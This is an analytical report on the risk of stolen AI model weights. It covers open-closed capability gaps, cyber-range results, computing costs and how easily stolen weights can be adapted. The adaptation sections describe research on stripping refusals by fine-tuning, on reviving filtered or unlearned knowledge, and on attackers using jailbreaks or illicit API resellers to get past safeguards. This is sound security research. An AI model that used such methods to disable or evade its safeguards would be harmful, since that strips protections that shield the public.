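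The strictest of the proposed designs would have a new federal institute regulate developers of high-risk models. A developer would register and assess each model, the model would be assigned a tier based on its risk, and the developer would then submit a security plan for approval and inspection. The tier would serve the same purpose as a safeguards category does for plutonium, and an attractiveness scale could help set it.

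Another of their designs covers only companies that sell to the federal government. It would have three tiers, based on how sensitive the government's data is and how serious a failure would be. Because the tiers would depend on how a model is used and not on its weights, two agencies could run identical copies of a model under different security rules.

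## How much does a stolen model add to what anyone can download?

Plutonium is not freely available, so a terrorist group that steals some had no bomb material before and gains the full usefulness of what it took. The weapons laboratories can therefore score a material on its physical properties, without considering what the thief could have used instead.

Someone who steals model weights could have downloaded a good model for free, so the theft adds only the difference between the stolen model and the best one the thief could have got without stealing. If an open-weight model is better at everything, the stolen one adds nothing to what the thief can do. This is the reasoning behind the American and European exemptions.

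The useful thing to know about a stolen model is which tasks the thief can do with it and not with a free one. Subtracting one score from another doesn't capture this very well, as an example with nuclear material shows. Suppose a government gave away reactor-grade plutonium, which scores 2.13 on the laboratories' figure of merit. A group that stole weapons-grade plutonium, which scores 2.73, would have a better material, but it could already have built a device from the free one. If the free material scored 0.9 and the stolen material 1.5, the difference would still be 0.6, but the theft would take the group from an unattractive material to a usable one.

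### How many months behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by asking how long ago the best closed models were only as good as the best open one is now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the gap averaged four months over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index combining many benchmarks, then looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model can count as level under this test even if its estimated score is slightly lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

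The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2.

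The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at hacking in more detail in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. On a 32-step range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the range results less because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

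Epoch AI's page of findings, *Open-weight models*, has newer figures for two narrower fields. The table lists the main measurements.

| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May | general | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | April | general (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | about 8 |
| CAISI | July | general (GLM-5.2) | about 6 |
| CAISI | July | hacking (GLM-5.2) | about 4 |
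| AISI | July | hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September | visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 |

These figures don't show a clear trend because the organisations used different tests and models. But AISI found in its own tests that the gap in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, later narrowed.

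The true gap is probably somewhat larger than Epoch's general figure. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Its index also leaves out models that companies have kept to themselves. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models have tended to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores.

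A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the leading models are improving. A Lyptus Research study, covered by The Decoder, measured hacking ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, and the leading models had doubled their task length every 5.7 months since 2024. This suggests that the best open models could manage tasks roughly half as long as the best closed ones could.

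An attacker may be able to make up some of that by spending more. In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it process and write five times as much text. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But spending more doesn't always help. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled.

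### Where the gap is wide

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 vary widely by task. The last column gives the best score among three closed models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
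| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| Building browser exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The near-tie in mathematics is not very informative because all the models get almost every problem right. Harder problems might separate them. In software, the gap is 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 38 points on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Tuning to public benchmarks may explain only part of this difference, since the tasks differ too.

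The contrast is sharper for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026 and planned to release as an open-weight model by 27 July. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported a score of 57 on a popular general index, just behind the two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also ranked above Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text models. By those results, stealing a closed model would seem almost pointless.

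The two government institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then tested whether Kimi K3 could build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program, but it never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws. Running such code lets an attacker take over the target, so the 32% score greatly overstates how far Kimi K3 could replace one of those models for building these attacks.

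On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven. One in ten might be enough for a criminal who tries many weakly defended companies and doesn't care which ones he gets into. A spy who wants to get into one particular network, and may get only one try before somebody notices, has much more reason to want the better model.

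None of these tests measure help with making biological weapons, the danger most developers list first. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. The gap for biological weapons could be larger or smaller than the one these tests show.

### A hard network and a few months

Unlike The Last Ones, AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no route deliberately built in for the attacker to find. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

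AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run (11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, respectively, according to Constantin), while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

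AISI's test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the attacker extra access at the start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The results therefore don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a real company. But switching off the safeguards makes the test a more realistic measure of what a stolen model could do, since a thief wouldn't leave them on.

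A lag of a few months can decide whether a model always fails at a task or always succeeds. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two leading closed models on the general index. Less than four months later, AISI was testing a model that succeeded in every attempt on a network Sol could not break. That interval is about as long as Epoch's average gap between open and closed models.

AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any open-weight model, but open-weight models would probably fail it. Epoch's October estimate puts the best of them, GLM-5.3, roughly where closed models were in March or April, before OpenAI released Sol. If so, somebody who stole Astra's weights in November would have gained the ability to break into a kind of network that no free model could break into.

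A stolen copy adds most against targets that are too hard for free models but within reach of the best closed one. It adds less against a weakly defended network, which a free model may break into after a few tries. It also adds less against fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against such targets.

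Free models also move into that middle range. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker doesn't need a stolen model to do this, except perhaps to do it faster or more cheaply. The advantage of a stolen model shrinks as free models catch up with it.

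### Why one average hides the jump

Irregular, a security company, also tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills, where their scores were much closer. Astra averaged 100% on attacking simulated networks and Sol 94%. The averages were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. It would be hard to predict from these scores that one model beats Zero Energy every time and the other never does.

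Part of the explanation may be that a long attack needs many steps to go right. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model that fails any step fails the whole attack. A model with a 94% chance of completing each step would succeed in about 14% of its attempts (0.94^32). At 99% per step, it would succeed in about 72%. An increase of five percentage points per step therefore makes the whole attack about five times as likely to succeed. Real models can retry failed steps, so the actual figures will differ, but small improvements in reliability can still greatly increase success on a long task.

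Measuring the lag in months can also hide a jump in capability. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, only four months earlier. Yet GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, which came out in April, scored 57%. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits. A four-month lag is compatible with such a large difference in scores because when a new closed model leaps ahead, the capability gap between it and the best open model widens immediately, but the lag in months grows only one day at a time.

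yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes the same distinction with a general index. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. A thief would presumably go for Fable 5 and not GPT-5.4, so the nine-point distance is the better guide to what a theft would add. AISI is similarly careful about its own figure of 4 to 7 months, which it says does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps.

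### Why steal a model you can rent?

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so anyone can pay to use it. For most purposes, this is a good argument against worrying about theft. Someone who wants software written or contracts translated can use the best public model, and a stolen copy would add little except privacy from the developer.

This objection is much weaker for uses that the developer tries to block. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. In OpenAI's own tests with hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, but a break-in like the one on Zero Energy takes hours of work, and a customer would have to keep getting past the refusals without OpenAI noticing. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests and monitors more of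 the context.

The company can keep improving these defences after release. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, so a jailbreak that works today may soon stop working for customers. It would keep working on a stolen copy, whose users the company can't monitor or ban. The only defences left in that copy are the refusals trained into the weights, which are often easy to remove, according to AISI.

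Attackers can get around account controls by buying access to models from resellers, who provide it through programming interfaces (APIs). In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as linking lower costs for attackers to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". If a developer bans a reseller's account, the attacker can look for another reseller. But resold access still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can filter it and eventually cut it off.

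The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. Open models seem good enough for these attackers, and refusals do little to stop them. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. An attacker might reasonably prefer a weaker model that complies to a stronger one that mostly refuses. A stolen model should therefore be compared with whichever of the two works better for the job.

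Outsiders can't rent a model that its developer has kept back. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one step lower, at "High". At that point, outsiders other than invited testers would have had to steal Astra to use it, and no public benchmark would have shown how far ahead it was of the models anyone can download.

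## How easily can stolen weights be adapted to a thief's purpose?

Stolen weights are easy to adapt when the model already has the ability the thief wants but has been trained to refuse such requests. Adapting a model that never learned the relevant knowledge takes more work, but in published experiments the extra computing has often cost less than $100.

The Department of Energy's levels B, C and D grade nuclear material by how much work a thief would need to do to adapt it, from metal that needs only casting to low-grade material that needs long chemical processing. Many thieves of model weights would not need to adapt them. For example, a company that wants a competitor's model for writing software can use it as it is, so for that purpose the weights are like level B metal. Adaptation matters for uses the developer has tried to prevent, such as making biological weapons or breaking into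 networks.

Developers try to prevent these uses by training the model to refuse or by keeping the knowledge needed for them out of the model. Refusals are like removable packaging around usable material. A model without the knowledge is closer to dilute material, which a thief has to process before using. The comparison with dilution is imperfect because dilute material still contains all of its plutonium, whereas the thief has to get the model's missing knowledge from elsewhere.

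### Removing refusals

Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but leaves most of its abilities in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites evidence that this training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. They could raise the score of every model above 0.74, including five that other researchers had hardened. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the results would have included some models that complied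 readily but had lost much of the ability needed to give useful answers.

Most of those models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, and there is less evidence on the cost for large ones. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* gives a second-hand account of an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The evaluators compared its dangerous capabilities to those of GPT-5.2. An expert reduced Kimi K2.5's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing power and about ten hours of work.

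Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this risk comes mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise. Some of them work for Z.ai, which releases such models and so has an interest in that view. The Kimi figure suggests expertise is a bigger obstacle than the price of the training itself.

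The obstacle also has to be overcome only once. Tse and colleagues point out that whoever modifies a model can pass the result on to many users. A small group that could never adapt a stolen model itself might still get a copy that someone else has adapted. Every kilogram of plutonium, by contrast, needs its own chemical processing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled adversary with millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could do a lot of extra training but could not build such a model from scratch.

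Further training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, with little or no loss of general ability. One test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Anyone who had tested only the released model would have badly underestimated the weights' capabilities.

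The researchers then trained the model on biology problems and on using a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, but it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. At the time, o3 was a leading closed OpenAI model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two performed about equally.

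Training for hacking achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its improvement on harder, professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too early on promising approaches.

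Repeated attempts raised the model's success rate, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live network.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" threshold in biology or hacking. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, and its researchers acknowledged that larger training sets or better software around the model might have made it more capable.

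The experiment suggests that fine-tuning is good at bringing out abilities a model already has and much worse at creating new ones. That was reassuring about hacking in 2025, because the best models were weak at long attacks, but it is much less reassuring for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which has broken into a hardened test network without human help. A stolen copy of such a model would already have the general competence that OpenAI could not train into gpt-oss.

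### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could make a model durably ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For some models, they first removed documents that might teach this biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase.

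The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They did much worse on questions about the biology that had been filtered out, and in one question format they did no better than chance. Those biology questions covered harmless knowledge, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

To compare filtering with other protections, the team also took an unfiltered model and applied "circuit breaking", a method used after training to scramble how a model internally processes a topic. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. The circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the removed biology. Almost any further training can undo protections like circuit breaking, while restoring a filtered model's missing knowledge requires someone to supply the right information.

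The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the removed subject for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier protections withstood.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one fine-tuning run on a protein language model costs around $50. The run uses about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. By comparison, uranium enriched to 5% still needs about 30% of the total enrichment work to reach 90%.

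The data could cost much more than the computing. As a harmless substitute for dangerous material, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research dataset that had cost more than $200,000 to create, including its tests. They thought a suitable dataset might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their substitute. The protection therefore depends on how easily an attacker can get the missing information, which the developer mostly cannot control.

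#### Supplying the information in the prompt

A thief may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

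This result is weaker than it may sound, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. A person who can find the right document can often read it without a model's help. The harder case is a long project that needs many documents and some judgement about which ones to trust. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no direct test of whether a large model without background knowledge would handle such a project as well as a model with it. Human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, so the model without that knowledge may well do worse.

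### Newer attempts at durable ignorance

Removing knowledge after training, known as "unlearning", is cheaper for the developer than filtering the training data because it needs no new model, but it is much less durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation in which more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge came back after retraining. Unlearning is therefore like packaging nuclear material more tightly, because most of the knowledge is still in the weights.

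Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared data filtering with unlearning, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, their best filter, which removed individual words and phrases, took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning did. Ordinary filtering, which removes whole documents, took only 1.5 times as much.

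In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi went further by suppressing medical knowledge throughout training. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals to push the model away from learning the subject. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
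|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the required fine-tuning by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. The increase with model size is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. That figure is not comparable to the 300 million tokens in O'Brien's experiment, because predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about biology. Even after the suppressed models had caught up at predicting text, they did worse on medical questions.

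Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from protein sequences and can help design new proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data and then measured how much fine-tuning was needed to restore the lost performance. Fine-tuning cost less than $80 even for their largest model, which has 3 billion weights. A thief could easily find the relevant protein data, since most of it is public.

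Their model with 3 billion weights was 20 times as large as one with 150 million but took roughly 50 times as much computing to repair. If language models followed the same pattern, O'Brien's $50 repair would cost about $20,000 for a model 100 times as large. This is a crude extrapolation from a different kind of model, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of several thousand before repair cost as much as developing a leading system.

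### What filtering does not cover

Filtering seems to work best for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it is much less effective against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, because a model can learn those without specialised knowledge.

Hacking is a more important gap. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A developer that wants to sell a good programming model can hardly filter out training data about software flaws, so refusals may be the only protection against hacking that is built into the weights.

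Filtering can also fail in biology, where it looks most promising. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of filtering matter, but developers publish too few details for outsiders to tell what went wrong.

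### Are closed models harder to adapt?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because outside researchers cannot fine-tune the weights of closed ones. A closed model could be easier to adapt because its developer never expected strangers to have the weights.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found no tamper-resistant safeguards in several major open releases, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. It credited some closed developers with protecting their weights instead. Once a thief has the weights, that protection is useless, as are the classifiers around Fable 5.

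Closed developers sometimes filter their training data. The biology filters for gpt-oss, for example, came from GPT-4o, a closed model. But closed developers have a commercial reason to keep biology knowledge in their models, since they can sell it to vetted biologists while blocking other customers from it.

How much work a thief has to do also depends on which copy is stolen. The o3 that Wallace and colleagues used for their biology comparison was an internal "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, so someone who stole a file like that would have no refusals to remove. Developers need such versions for safety tests, so there is a good case for guarding them at least as closely as the released model.

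A developer could make theft less rewarding by storing the weights that hold sensitive knowledge separately, under stricter guard. A thief who reached only the main file would then get a less useful model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that can run with or without the part that handles a chosen topic. Maiwald and colleagues describe this type of method as concentrating the sensitive knowledge in a small share of the weights, which the developer can cut out before release.

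But a thief may not get the software that makes a closed model work well. Most of the biology gains in OpenAI's experiment came from removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. Stolen weights would come without a browser, and perhaps without the code for running and fine-tuning the model, which developers of open models usually publish.

This would probably delay a thief more than stop one. Web browsers and software for AI agents are widely available, and the hacking results barely depended on browsing, which helped the model make progress only 4% of the time in OpenAI's tests. A capable team could probably rebuild most of what it needed, while a small group might get stuck before it could start removing the model's refusals. No public experiment seems to have measured this part of the work.

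### The comparison with denatured plutonium

Plutonium can be denatured by adding plutonium-238, which gives off a lot of heat. Like filtering a model's training data, this is meant to make the product less useful from the start, so that some protection remains after a theft.

Supporters of both ideas have tended to test them against weak opponents. The low early estimates of how much plutonium-238 was needed often assumed one simple type of weapon. Similarly, Casper and colleagues note that researchers who invent tamper-resistant training often report that it survives thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams have attacked the same kinds of defence, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. (Filtering has done better, but its longest test was by the team that proposed it.)

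Chemistry cannot separate plutonium-238 from the other isotopes, so a bomb-maker has to design around the heat, whereas an able adversary can repair a filtered model by fine-tuning it. After Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model, it performed almost identically to an unfiltered one, even when they trained both further on new tasks. In that respect, filtering is more like mixing plutonium with uranium, which a thief with the right chemistry can undo.

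The plutonium's heat affects every weapon made from it, though the heat is a bigger problem for some designers than others, whereas filtering affects only the subjects that the developer removed. Filtering out dangerous biology leaves a model just as useful to a thief who wants to use it for hacking or sell it. Even a perfect biology filter would therefore be a poor reason to guard the weights less closely, unless biology was the only thing that made them worth stealing.

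## How much computing power does a thief need?

Running one copy of a stolen model takes fairly little computing power. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it in July 2026, runs on a single server that rents for about $58 an hour. Running thousands of copies at once, or training the model further to keep up with its competitors, takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

### Memory for one copy

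AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are fast only when the numbers they need are in their own memory. The minimum hardware for a model therefore depends mainly on how much memory its weights take up:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1.5 terabytes. The model fits on one such server and leaves about a third of the memory for the text it is processing.

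Developers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. In October, the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four B200 chips, which have 768 gigabytes of memory in total. Compression also reduces file size, which affects how hard the weights are to remove from a developer's network.

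The table adds two Moonshot models. Most of their hardware figures come from *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), both by the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models.

| Model | Weights | Memory, compressed | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | under 768 GB | 4 B200s or 4 B300s |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | about 640 GB | 4 B300s or 8 H200s |
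| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB for the weights alone | 8 B300s, 16 B200s or 32 H100s |

A small difference in a model's size can change which hardware can hold it. Kimi K3 is about 25 gigabytes too large for eight B200s, according to calculations by Spheron, a cloud company. At half a byte per weight, the model should take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit, but the actual files are about 160 gigabytes larger. Eight of the newer B300s have 2,304 gigabytes of memory and can hold the model, though vLLM's developers call even that a tight fit.

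Kimi K3 also runs on older chips. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran it on 32 of Nvidia's H100s, which are not on vLLM's list of supported hardware for the model. The model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started.

Memory is the main obstacle because these models do relatively little calculation for their size. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, and Mistral says Large 4 uses 49 billion out of a trillion. But the next token may need a different set of weights, so all of them have to be in memory.

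OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, which could be much larger than Kimi K3. Even a model with 10 trillion weights at one byte each would fit on five servers, each with eight B300s. Size isn't a reliable guide to ability. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion weights.

### What a server costs

In November, one B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, eight would cost $57.52 an hour, about $1,400 a day or $504,000 a year. Hyperstack's 32 older chips cost $64 an hour, so a thief who could not get the newest hardware would pay only slightly more. The five servers for the hypothetical 10-trillion-weight model would cost $288 an hour.

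A thief with only one job to run would use these chips inefficiently. In vLLM's tests, Kimi K3 produced 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GB300s, a version of the B300. That rose to 370 when a small model drafted the text and Kimi K3 checked it. At the B300 price, 16 chips cost $115 an hour, or about $270 per million tokens at the slower speed and $86 at the faster one. Moonshot charges customers $15 per million output tokens, according to its product site (Kimi, 2026).

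Moonshot can charge so much less because it handles many customers' requests on the same chips. It recommends groups of 64 or more for efficient service. A thief working on a small scale would pay several times the commercial price for each token, but the total cost could still be small.

### Ord's argument that stolen weights are worth less

In early 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued that theft might become less worthwhile as running costs grew. At the time, training ever-larger models was reportedly bringing only modest gains, while OpenAI's o1 gave better answers when it could use more computing power on each question.

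In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considered what would happen if training stalled at about the level of GPT-4 while developers used 100 times as much computing power to run their models. Someone who stole the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million two years later. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and Ord expected that doing so on the scale of the leading AI companies would cost far more than the theft had saved in training.

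An online essay from January 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, applied similar reasoning to terrorist groups and states. A terrorist group would struggle to pay for much output from a model that is expensive to run. If one state stole another's model, the state with more chips and electricity might still get more use from it.

Ord softened the claim that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), writing that the value of securing weights falls only "somewhat", with an important exception. Someone who wants help with a few hard tasks, such as making a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't need to run the model at scale. If extra computing power improves the answers, more models will be good enough for that person's purpose.

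Some of those models will be free, which gives the thief less reason to steal one. Ord estimated that using ten times as much computing power on a task can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much in training. But the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. This seemed to happen to GLM-5.2, which stalled partway through a simulated attack. If a free model's performance levels off before it can do the job, the thief needs better weights.

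#### Where the extra computing power goes

The argument holds only if training has stalled, but there is good evidence from 2026 that it hasn't. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as the Moonshot models before it. Mistral raised Large 4's score on a programming test from 28% to 41% with three more weeks of training. Those improvements are in the weights, so a thief would get them without paying for the training.

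Better weights can also make a model cheaper to run. In the British tests on a hardened network, a typical break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than half as much as one by GPT-6 Astra.

Ord also considered a future in which developers use the extra computing power during training. His example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It played thousands of games against itself, searching many moves ahead before each turn. DeepMind then trained its neural network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so the network could play better with less searching. Repeating the process improved the network further.

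Ord thought the effects of this approach on AI governance were harder to predict. For theft, it seems to reverse his original argument. The developer pays for the long search once, and anyone who copies the weights gets part of the benefit.

### One break-in or 10,000 agents

GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That cost probably reflects OpenAI's prices to customers, whereas a thief would have to pay for a whole server. Renting a server with eight B300s for 15.4 hours would cost about $890, and renting the five servers needed to run a 10-trillion-weight model would cost about $4,400. These figures are rough because Astra's size is unpublished and a stolen copy might run more slowly on the thief's hardware. Even if the true costs are several times higher, a criminal group could afford one attack.

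OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work for a single agent. The $168 run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate per agent, OpenAI's project would have cost about $9.6 million.

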